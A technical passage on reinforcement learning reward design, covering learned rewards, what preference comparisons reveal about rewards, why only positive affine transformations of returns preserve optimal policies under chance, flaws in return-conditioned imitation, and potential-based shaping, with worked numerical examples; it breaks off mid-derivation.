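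These results are good evidence that the learned reward speeds up training, but weaker evidence that it preserves the optimal policies, because nobody knows the true optimum in these tasks. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are "not strictly met". For example, the theorem covers rewards that depend on the current state and action, but a reward given every 20 steps also depends on what happened earlier. The delayed reward is also more informative than a single success or failure at the end, since its total can distinguish a mediocre run from a good one. If the reward were 1 for success and 0 for failure, all failures would tie, and the labels would not show which came closest to succeeding.

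### What a finite sample loses

The theorem assumes that the two rewards rank every pair of trajectories the same way. SORS trains its reward only on trajectories in its buffer, and at the settings above it draws about a million pairs during training. A binary tree with 20 steps has more than 500 billion pairs of trajectories. The network extrapolates the ranking to trajectories that the agent has never produced.

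Ranking most pairs of trajectories correctly does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, and the network ranks them all correctly except that it moves the 500th-best to the top. It gets 499 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9%. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose the 500th-best trajectory. If the network had instead swapped two trajectories near the bottom, the agent's choice would not have changed.

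The agent searches for the highest learned return, so it tends to find trajectories that the network overrates. SORS can correct these mistakes because each overrated trajectory the agent produces enters the buffer, where its low sparse return counts against it in later comparisons. This only works for trajectories that the agent tries. If the network underrates the best trajectory, the agent may never produce it and the mistake may persist. Memarian and colleagues report that training on pairs produced a ranking comparable to the true one in practice, but they leave guarantees under weaker assumptions to future work.

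### What comparisons determine about a reward

People can also rank trajectories. In one common form of reward learning, a person picks the better of two trajectories, and a program fits a reward to many such choices. Skalse and colleagues asked how much an unlimited amount of this data could determine about the true reward.

Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake. Their choices then show only the order of the returns, not their sizes, because the person always chooses a return of 10 over a return of 9, just as they always choose it over a return of 0.

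Now suppose that the person makes more mistakes when the returns are close. A standard model of this is Boltzmann noise, in which the probability of choosing τ₁ over τ₂ is

P = e^(βG(τ₁)) / (e^(βG(τ₁)) + e^(βG(τ₂))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Solving for the difference in return gives

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, a trajectory chosen over another 73% of the time has a return higher by 1, and one chosen 95% of the time has a return higher by about 3. Skalse and colleagues use this formula to recover the reward of a single step by comparing it with an empty sequence, whose return is 0. Noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in return.

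Even unlimited data leave some changes to the reward undetermined. The results differ between complete trajectories, which begin in a start state, and fragments, which can be any finite part of a trajectory:

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect | Are they harmless for finding an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments | Any change to the reward of impossible transitions | Yes |
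| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every start state; any change to the reward of unreachable transitions | Yes, for behaviour from the start states |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive constant | Yes, for behaviour from the start states |
| Noiseless order of fragments | Always multiplication by a positive constant and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change to step rewards that keeps their order and keeps zeros at zero | Yes in a deterministic environment, but not always in a stochastic one |
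| Noiseless order of complete trajectories | At least the changes listed for lotteries, and more in some environments | Yes in a deterministic environment for behaviour from the start states, but not always in a stochastic one |

A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. Someone who prefers a sure return of 6 to an even chance of 10 or 0 gives information about the sizes of the returns, because the second option averages 5. Preferences between lotteries therefore determine the return up to a positive affine transformation.

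The potential must be the same in every start state because people may compare trajectories that start in different states. If start state A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 5, shaping lowers every return from B by 5. This can change whether a trajectory from A or one from B ranks higher, so the effect can show up in the comparison data. However, it can't change the best action in either state.

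Two small tasks from the first version of the work show that the order of fragments determines more about the reward in some tasks than in others. In one, a single state has two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, which ties with taking the second action once. Any reward that preserves this tie must keep the ratio between the two actions' rewards, so only the overall scale remains unknown. In the other task, the agent has one action, which gives a positive reward on the first step and 0 after that. The order is the same whether the first reward is 1 or 1,000, so the data contain no information about its size.

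Changing the sizes of step rewards can change which route is best. Suppose one route gives rewards of 3 and then 3, and another gives 5 and then 0, with no discounting. The first route is better, with a total of 6 against 5. If we square each step reward, the second is better, with 25 against 18. In a deterministic environment, comparing the two routes would reveal the change, so noiseless data are sufficient there. The same kind of change can be harmful when the data don't reveal it.

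Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for a new reward R₂ to have the same optimal policies as R₁ in a given environment. There must be a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that, for every state s and action a,

the average over next states s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best value that the agent can achieve from s under the new reward. Optimal actions achieve this value and all others fall short. Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant always satisfy the condition. So does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average.

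The condition applies to one environment. If a transition is impossible during training but possible in deployment, the comparisons do not constrain its reward. An agent may then pursue a reward that the network assigned arbitrarily.

### When an order also determines sizes

The tie in the one-state task suggests that enough comparisons can determine sizes even without noise. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If γ is at least 0.5 and two step rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories alike, including those that the environment can't produce, their returns differ only by a positive affine transformation. This is possible because the return is a discounted sum of the same step rewards in many combinations, so a change to one reward affects many comparisons at once.

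In general, no step reward has a return equal to the square or the logarithm of the original return on every conceivable trajectory. A designer who wants to train on such a transformation may therefore have to assign the transformed return as a trajectory-level reward.

Skalse and Abate add that the result can fail if we compare only the trajectories that are possible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has a single history, a step reward can produce any transformation of the return. This applies to a language model writing one answer, since its state is the whole text so far. The designer can transform the score of the finished answer in any way and give the result as the reward on the last token.

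### Learning from people's preferences

The results on noisy choices assume that people compare returns and that their errors follow the Boltzmann model. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) questions the first assumption. In its example, a robot has to reach a treasure and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one fragment the robot takes one step towards a dead end, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. The returns are −1 and −2, but most people would prefer the second fragment because they consider what will happen next. A chess player might likewise prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen, even though they care only about winning.

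A program that fits only the reward within the fragment can therefore learn the wrong goal. Marklund and Van Roy add an estimate of future value, V, to the score:

score = sum of the rewards in the fragment + V(final state).

The program fits the rewards and V together. V captures what the person expects to happen, so a mistaken belief about the environment need not distort the learned reward. If a reward can express the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person's choices between fragments are consistent with those preferences, then the learned reward provably expresses them.

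The second assumption is a problem for language models. Fitting sizes to choice rates requires many comparisons of the same pair, but as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, real datasets usually contain only one. The rates can also be misleading. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Boltzmann model assigns the same size to both differences.

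The size of an improvement can matter here even though writing an answer is deterministic. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only the order of answers within prompts can always find the best available model. In their proof, two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Both produce the same data, so any such algorithm gives them the same model, which is wrong for at least one of them.

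This is consistent with the ranking theorem, which lets the policy choose freely in every state. A model with that freedom would give the best answer to all three prompts. A real model has limited capacity and has to stay close to its pretrained version, so improving its answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum observed this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts they tracked ended higher than it began.

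Five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, as a measure of how strongly they preferred it, and gave over 25,000 judgments. They said that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO. In full training runs, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Training on amounts did better than DPO when the difference between answers was substantive (47.2% to 44.8%) and worse when it was stylistic (55.6% to 66.7%). The labellers did not pay the amounts they stated, so the measured sizes may still be inaccurate.

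Combining different people's choices loses more information. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 1. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, A wins about 55% of comparisons and has the higher average reward. If the majority instead prefers A by 2.3 and the minority prefers B by 5, A still wins about 55%, but B has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons alone can't determine the ranking by average reward when there are at least two types of user. Some information about who made each choice is also needed.

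An approximate answer may still be possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes work that uses "distortion" to measure the worst-case loss of average welfare. If each person contributes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. This bound rises as people make fewer mistakes, because their choices then contain less information about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

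## What chance does to transformed returns

The ranking theorem of Memarian and colleagues covers only deterministic environments, where an agent can follow any trajectory with certainty. When chance affects the outcome, an action leads to a probability distribution over trajectories. A transformation can preserve the ranking of trajectories and still change which distribution has the highest average return.

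### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a task has one start state and lasts one step. The safe action returns 9. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A threshold reward may or may not favour the safe action, depending on the cutoff:

| Training reward | Safe action | Risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
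| Original return | 9 | 2.8 | Safe |
| Threshold reward, c = 9 | 1 | 0.2 | Safe |
| Threshold reward, c = 10 | 0 | 0.2 | Risky |

The highest possible return is 10, so c = 10 corresponds to a tolerance of ε = 0, for which Lin and Zhou claim exact preservation. The task also meets their condition on start states, because its only start state can lead to a return of 10. Yet an agent that maximises this threshold reward gets an average return 6.2 below the best it could achieve. Any cutoff with 9 < c ≤ 10 has the same effect.

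Strictly increasing transformations can also change the optimal policy. In the parcel task with γ = 0.9, the corridor returns 9 and the yard averages 8.72. If the designer squares the returns, the corridor is worth 81 and the yard 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 12.96 = 82.59, so the robot should cross the yard instead. The safe-or-risky task is less sensitive, since squaring leaves the safe action ahead by 81 to 20.8, and the designer would have to raise the returns to the 16th power before the risky action won.

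### The gap in the proof

The gap is in the proof of Lin and Zhou's Lemma 28, which argues by contradiction, shifting probability from a trajectory below the cutoff onto a good one. For a policy that always takes the safe action, this would shift a probability of 1 from the trajectory worth 9 to the trajectory worth 10. No policy can do this, because the trajectory worth 10 has probability 0.2 × P(risky), and the environment fixes the factor of 0.2, so the probability is at most 0.2.

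The lemma's conclusion, that an optimal policy never produces a trajectory below the cutoff, is also false here. Every policy in this task falls short of 10 at least 80% of the time, so the lemma would imply that the task has no optimal policy. But an optimal policy must exist, because one of the two actions is at least as good as the other.

The argument holds even in a stochastic environment under the stronger condition that some policy reaches the cutoff c with certainty from every start state. Any policy that maximises the threshold reward then gets a return of at least c every time. The safe-or-risky task meets this condition with c = 9.

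The repaired guarantee only sets a lower bound on the return, though. If the risky action paid 10 with probability 0.95, it would average 9.55 and be the better choice. A cutoff of 9 would still favour the safe action, by 1 to 0.95, and the agent would lose 0.55 in average return.

### Why only straight lines are safe

Replacing the return G(τ) with f(G(τ)) preserves the optimal policies in every stochastic environment exactly when f is positive affine, meaning that f(G) = aG + b with a > 0.

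Replacing the return G with aG + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the ranking of policies. The average of aG + b is a times the average of G, plus b, so every policy's value changes in the same way.

The other direction takes four steps:

1. f must be strictly increasing. If a return x is lower than z but f(x) ≥ f(z), offer the agent a choice between a sure x and a sure z. Taking x is then optimal under the transformed reward, which is a mistake.
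2. Take any three returns x < y < z. Offer a choice between a sure y and a lottery that pays z with probability p and x otherwise. Under the original reward, the two options tie when p = (y − x)/(z − x). Under the transformed reward, they tie when p = (f(y) − f(x))/(f(z) − f(x)).
3. If these two tie points differ, choose a p between them. One reward now favours the lottery and the other favours the sure return, so the transformation has reversed the best action.
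4. To avoid this, the tie points must agree for all x, y and z. This means that the point (y, f(y)) always lies on the straight line through (x, f(x)) and (z, f(z)). So f is a straight line, and by step 1 it slopes upwards.

For example, suppose the possible returns are 0, 6 and 10. A gamble between 10 and 0 ties with a sure 6 when the probability of 10 is 0.6. Squaring the returns lowers this tie point to 0.36. An agent trained on squared returns would therefore prefer an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 6, because the gamble's average square is 50 rather than 36, even though its average return is only 5. Taking square roots instead raises the tie point to about 0.77, so the agent would choose a sure 6 over a 70% chance of 10, which averages 7.

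Because step 3 outright reverses which action is best, a curved transformation cannot guarantee even one-way preservation. But the theorem covers all stochastic environments, and a designer who knows the probabilities in a particular task can check whether any choice falls between the two tie points. The constants a and b may also differ between start states, provided that the policy can act differently in each, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

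Economists know this result from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The choices determine this function up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem with the return as the utility. They show that in their setting, where trajectories never end, step rewards can produce every positive affine transformation of the return. To multiply the return by a and add b, the designer multiplies all rewards by a and adds potential-based shaping that gives every start state a potential of −b.

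Squaring the return makes an agent risk-seeking, and taking its square root makes the agent risk-averse. If a designer has good reasons to want a cautious robot, then the average return was the wrong standard of success, and preserving the policies that maximize it is no longer the aim.

### Tasks with only two possible returns

Step 2 of the proof needs three different returns. If every trajectory returns either L or a higher value H, any function with f(H) > f(L) agrees with a straight line on the returns that can occur:

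f(G) = f(L) + (G − L) · (f(H) − f(L)) / (H − L)

When a task has only two possible returns, a lower one L and a higher one H, every increasing transformation of the return is affine. So is a threshold reward with a cutoff above L and no higher than H. Maximising the expected value of any of these means maximising the probability of H, so the optimal policies stay the same however much chance is involved, and the start-state condition is unnecessary. Examples include a game that ends in a win or a loss and a program that either passes its tests or fails.

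Small changes to a game can remove the exception. Suppose the game can also end in a draw, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One line of play forces a draw, and another wins 30% of the time and loses otherwise, for an average of −0.4. The draw is better on average, but a cutoff of 1 treats it as a loss and favours the second line. Discounting and a small cost per step have a similar effect, because both make an early win worth more than a late one.

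### When the best action depends on reward already earned

Under the original objective, reward that the agent has already collected is a constant and doesn't affect what it should do next. A curved transformation can change this. Suppose the cutoff is 10 and the agent faces one last choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 5 or 0. The gamble averages 2.5, so it is always the better choice under the original reward. Under the threshold reward, the answer depends on how much the agent holds:

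| Reward already earned | Chance of reaching 10 with the sure 1 | Chance with the gamble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| At least 5, less than 9 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| At least 9, less than 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure 1 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 | Either |

To have the best chance of reaching the cutoff, an agent that has collected a reward of 9 so far should play safe, and one that has collected 5 should gamble. If both arrive at the same final state, a policy that depends only on that state can't treat them differently. When the two cases are equally likely, such a policy reaches the cutoff half the time, whichever action it chooses. A policy that also depends on the reward so far reaches it 75% of the time.

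Designers can fix this by adding the running total to the state. This helps the agent maximise the threshold reward, but it doesn't make that reward a better objective. The agent that reaches the cutoff 75% of the time averages a return of 8.75, while one that always gambles averages 9.5.

Without discounting, exponential transformations keep the reward already earned from affecting the agent's choice. If the agent holds h and then earns x, e^(β(h + x)) = e^(βh) · e^(βx), so the reward already earned multiplies the value of both options by the same factor. But exponentials are not affine, so they can still favour the wrong action. With the transformation −e^(−G), an agent facing this choice takes the sure 1 however much it holds.

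### Copying lucky episodes

Methods that learn from high-return episodes show these problems in practice. In return-conditioned supervised learning, developers train a model on recorded episodes to predict the agent's action from the state and the return that followed. They then give the model a high return as input and carry out the action it predicts. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021).

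Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that such a model would learn from unlimited data as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the policy that produced the recordings and g is the requested return. Actions gain weight if g often followed them. In the safe-or-risky task, a request for 10 therefore leads to the risky action every time, and a request for 9 leads to the safe one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem as a preference for actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high expectation.

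Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that are equally common in the data. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the episodes that returned 1, two thirds used the sure action and one third used this gamble. A model that copies these episodes gets an average return of (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the sure action would return 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

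They tested this task and two games. In their Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded episodes come from a policy that always plays there. In their version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the agent gets 1 for making a tile of 128 and 0 otherwise. They compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action, and with their own method, ESPER. The table gives the best average return of each method over three runs, where 1 is the highest possible:

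| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues also report that Decision Transformer could not exceed a return of 0.2 in Connect Four, a win rate of 60%, so the size of its shortfall in that game is unclear. In 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better when trained on all 5 million recorded steps than on 5% of them.

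The result for 2048 may look surprising, because the game's only returns are 0 and 1, and requesting 1 means requesting a win. That is the right objective, but copying winning episodes once does not maximise the chance of winning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with another example. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded agent took the bad action in 90% of episodes. Wins with the good action and wins with the bad action then each make up 9% of episodes. A model that copies the wins therefore takes each action half the time and wins 50% of its games, when it could win 90% by always taking the good action. Changing the request doesn't help, since the only other return is 0.

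Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee for environments that are almost deterministic. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most δ. Suppose also that at least a share α of the recorded episodes from each start state achieve the requested return, and that the request falls as the agent collects reward. With a suitable request, the policy then loses at most

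δ · (1/α + 3) · H²

compared with the optimum. With H = 10, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1%, this is 1.3 out of a possible 10. With δ = 1% it is 13, which is more than the agent could lose. If δ = 0, the loss is 0, even if the start state is random. So the method has a strong guarantee in deterministic environments, but a small amount of chance is enough to make the bound useless.

### Separating skill from luck

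Paster and colleagues show that a model can reliably fulfil a request exactly when knowing that an episode met the request doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does after each action. A request for a return of 10 in the safe-or-risky task doesn't meet this condition. Among episodes that returned 10, the risky action succeeded every time, whereas its true success rate is 20%.

ESPER therefore replaces the return of each episode with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into clusters, and another predicts the next state using the cluster label. Training penalises the first network whenever the label improves these predictions, so that the clusters carry information about the agent's choices but not about its luck. In the safe-or-risky task, there would ideally be one cluster of all the safe episodes, with an average return of 9, and one of all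 the risky episodes, with an average of 2.8. The highest return to request is then 9, and requesting it leads to the safe action.

The method's designers acknowledge that it needs a reasonable model of the environment, that training two networks against each other is sensitive to the settings, and that the clusters can vary from run to run, which affects final performance.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) keeps the imitation step but changes the definition of success. The designer scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. For example, an episode with a scaled return of 0.9 has a 90% chance of counting as a success. An episode's average label equals its scaled return, so the designer has in effect applied a positive affine transformation to the returns.

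The safe-or-risky task shows the difference that this makes. Suppose the agent starts by taking each action half the time, and then imitates the successful episodes once:

| Which episodes count as successes | Chance after safe | Chance after risky | New probability of safe | New expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before imitation) | – | – | 0.50 | 5.90 |
| Those that return 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.80 |
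| Those that return at least 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 7.97 |
| Each with probability return ÷ 10 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 7.53 |

A cutoff of 9 does better than the random labels here, and Russo gives a formula that explains why. The gain from a cutoff, relative to the gain from random labels, depends on two factors. The first is how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success, relative to the average chance. The second is the correlation between an action's value under the cutoff and its true value. A cutoff of 9 separates the actions more sharply than the random labels do and ranks them correctly, so the gain is 1.27 times as large. A cutoff of 10 separates them even more sharply but ranks them in the wrong order, so the gain is negative.

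Russo finds the same pattern in a larger example with 100 actions. One action reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return something close to 0 or 1. Moderately high cutoffs improve the policy much faster than the random labels do. Very high cutoffs make the policy worse because they select the volatile actions, and imitation "cannot re-create the luck", in Russo's words, that gave those actions their high returns.

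With the random labels, one round of imitation never lowers the expected return, but it may hardly raise it. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, a policy that starts by choosing between them at random improves its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo left open whether repeated rounds would converge to an optimal policy.

Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of tasks, repeated rounds of success conditioning converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the initial policy sometimes took. In each round, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by that action's expected return, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the safe-or-risky task, the odds of the safe action grow by a factor of 9/2.8 per round, so five rounds raise its probability from 50%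 to 99.7%. With the two nearly equal actions, the better one takes 230 rounds to reach 99%.

Repetition does not correct a bad cutoff. With c = 10, each round maximises the wrong quantity, and the agent settles on the risky action immediately. Repetition also requires new episodes from each new policy or good estimates of its returns. Developers working from a fixed set of recorded episodes may have neither.

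Standard return-conditioned models also can't combine the best parts of several recorded episodes. To address this, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, request in each state the highest future return that the data contain from there. This makes sense in a deterministic environment, where their analysis of finite data begins, but in the safe-or-risky task the request would be 10 and the model would choose the risky action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) addresses chance more directly. It relabels recorded games so that random transitions distort the value estimates less, then trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels.

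### The tasks that Lin and Zhou list

Lin and Zhou claim that their threshold reward preserves optimal policies in dialogue systems, Go, video games and every task with a single start state. The safe-or-risky task has a single start state, so the last claim is false. The others depend on whether chance plays a part and how many returns are possible. In the table, "yes" for a deterministic task assumes a cutoff equal to the best return from every start state:

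| Task | Does chance play a part? | Does the threshold reward preserve the optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Go, rewarded for winning | If the opponent's play varies | Yes |
| Go, rewarded by points margin | If the opponent's play varies | Only guaranteed against a deterministic opponent |
| Atari without random action repeats | Hardly | Yes, to the extent that the game is deterministic |
| Atari with random action repeats | Yes | Not in general |
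| Dialogue, rewarded only for success | Yes, through the user's replies | Yes |
| Dialogue with a cost per turn | Yes, through the user's replies | Not in general |

The rules of Go involve no chance, but the opponent is part of the agent's environment, so an opponent who varies their moves makes that environment stochastic. If the reward depends only on who wins, and there are no draws or discounting, the two-return exception applies and the threshold reward is safe. The threshold reward isn't safe if the original reward is the margin of victory, since the returns of 9, 10 and 1 in the safe-or-risky task could be margins. Even with a win-or-loss reward, Lin and Zhou's imitation step can go wrong, because an agent that copies its wins also copies bad moves that the opponent failed to punish.

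Their own experiments are of limited use for video games, because they ran Atari without random action repeats. Paster and colleagues describe Atari games as nearly deterministic. Suppose a player can get 10 by jumping across a gap or 9 by climbing a ladder. Without random repeats, a well-timed jump always works, and a cutoff of 10 correctly favours it. If random repeats make a quarter of the jumps fail, leaving the player with 1, jumping averages 7.75 and the ladder becomes the better route, but the cutoff still favours the jump.

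Opponents can cause the same problem. Suppose a combat game gives −2 per step and 100 for killing the opponent, and the designer sets a cutoff of 80. A certain kill on step 12 returns 76 and counts as a failure. A reckless attack on step 10 kills the opponent with probability 0.3 and otherwise gets the agent killed, for an average return of 10. The threshold reward still favours the attack, because it sometimes reaches the cutoff and the certain kill never does.

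In a dialogue, the randomness comes from the user. Suppose a booking assistant loses 1 point per turn and gets 20 for a correct booking. If it asks about the user's wishes, it always succeeds in six turns, for a return of 14. If it guesses, it finishes in two turns and is right 30% of the time, for a return of 18 or −2 and an average of 4. A cutoff of 15 trains it to guess, because only a correct guess returns more than 15. Without the penalty per turn, asking would do better under any usable cutoff.

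A language model that writes a single answer avoids these problems if each answer has a fixed score. But the score may be random, for example if it depends on which human rater sees the answer. A cutoff above 9, applied to each rating, then favours an answer that a fifth of raters give 10 and the rest give 1 over an answer that everyone gives 9. The designer can avoid this by averaging the ratings of each answer before applying the cutoff.

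## Step bonuses that cancel over a trajectory

A designer can leave the return G(τ) untransformed and train the agent on G(τ) + B(τ), where B(τ) is the discounted sum of all bonuses in the episode. How this affects the optimal policies depends on how much bonus each policy collects on average.

### Equal expected bonuses

Write b(π) for the expected bonus of a policy:

b(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · B(τ)

The agent then maximises J(π) + b(π). In a given environment, a bonus fully preserves the optimal policies for every original reward exactly when b(π) is the same for all policies.

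If the expected bonus b(π) is the same for all policies, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's value and doesn't change their ranking. If b(π) varies, shaping can make some optimal policies suboptimal. For example, when the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal before shaping, but only those with the highest b(π) are optimal afterwards.

A zero reward can't rule out one-way preservation, because every policy is already optimal under it. Suppose instead that the original return of every trajectory τ is −B(τ)/2. An optimal policy then minimizes the expected bonus b(π). In training, the agent receives −B(τ)/2 + B(τ) = B(τ)/2, so it maximizes b(π) instead. Unless b(π) is constant, no policy is optimal for both objectives. A guarantee for every reward therefore requires all policies to have the same expected bonus, even if only one-way preservation is needed.

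Individual trajectories can still have different bonuses if the expected bonus is the same under every policy. In the parcel task, suppose the designer gives a bonus of 1 for a clean run across the yard and −4 for landing in the mud. The yard's expected bonus is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as the corridor's. This bonus preserves the optimal policies for any reward in that environment, but only because the chance of mud is exactly 0.2. If it were 0.18, the yard's expected bonus would be 0.1.

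In a deterministic environment, every trajectory from a given start state must get the same bonus, although the amount may differ between start states.

### Small bonuses in a single task

A designer who cares about only one reward can use a weaker condition. It depends on the gap between the best policies and the next best, which is 9 − 8.72 = 0.28 in the parcel task with γ = 0.9.

Let Δ be the gap between the best and next-best values among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Randomised policies are excluded because they can come arbitrarily close to the best value, for example by taking the corridor 99.9% of the time, which would leave no gap. If the expected bonuses of any two deterministic policies differ by less than Δ, preservation is one-way, meaning that any deterministic policy that is optimal with the bonuses is also optimal without them,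 though the reverse may not hold. This is because a suboptimal policy's value is at least Δ below the best before bonuses, and the difference in bonuses is too small to close that gap.

The result extends to randomised policies if no state recurs within an episode, which the designer can ensure by including the step count in the state. Following a randomised policy is then equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random before the episode starts. The randomised policy's value is the average of the values of the deterministic policies it might choose, so it is optimal after shaping only if all of them are optimal.

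This is why a bonus of 0.2 for the yard was harmless and one of 0.5 was not. Preservation holds in only one direction, because even a tiny bonus can break a tie between two optimal policies and leave only one of them optimal. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since a bonus of 5 for the corridor exceeds the gap but is harmless because it favours the optimal route. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for step rewards, but checking it requires the transition probabilities for every state and action.

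Designers rarely know the gap, but they may still be able to limit how much original reward is lost to shaping. If expected bonuses differ by at most D between policies, any policy that is optimal after shaping is within D of optimal under the original reward, because a worse policy can become optimal only if its extra bonus makes up for its whole loss in original reward.

### Potential-based shaping

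Potential-based shaping provides feedback at every step while keeping the total the same. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For an episode of N steps,

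B(τ) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot control Φ(s₀), so if the final state has a potential of 0, every trajectory from a given start state receives the same bonus. The equal-bonus condition then holds for any transition probabilities. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ < 1 and the potential is bounded.

Suppose the designer of the parcel task chooses potentials of 9 for the depot, 10 for the hallway, 4 for the mud and 0 for the end of the episode:

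| Trajectory | First shaped reward | Second shaped reward | Shaped return | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, hallway, delivery | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Yard, delivery | 10 − 9 = 1 | – | 1 | 10 |
| Yard, mud, push on | 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | −5.4 | 3.6 |
| Yard, mud, give up | 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −9 | 0 |

All four returns fall by 9, but the feedback now arrives earlier. The first step gives 0 for the corridor and an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5.4 = −0.28 for the yard, so the robot can compare the routes without waiting for the delivery.

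The potential of each state in this example is the best expected return available from it. Klassen notes that this choice makes the best expected return under the shaped reward 0 in every state, which makes learning easy. Designers don't know these values before training, so they approximate them. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's lecture sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 10 steps away has a potential of −12.5.

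Potentials also remove the incentive to go in circles. In Klassen's bicycle example, a bonus of 3 for each step to the right made a step right and back worth 1. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position to the right, the step back loses the 3 that the step right gained, and the two steps together are worth −2, as they were before the bonus was added.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent standing still in a state with a potential of −10 receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step. Ending the episode from that state gives a bonus of 10, which waiting delays. If the agent waits one step and then ends the episode, its discounted bonuses total 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as if it had ended the episode immediately. More generally, Bahrpeyma points out that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping, even though single steps around a cycle can have positive bonuses.

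### The invariance theorem and its scope

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies for any transition probabilities and any original reward. Klassen's version of the proof starts from the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

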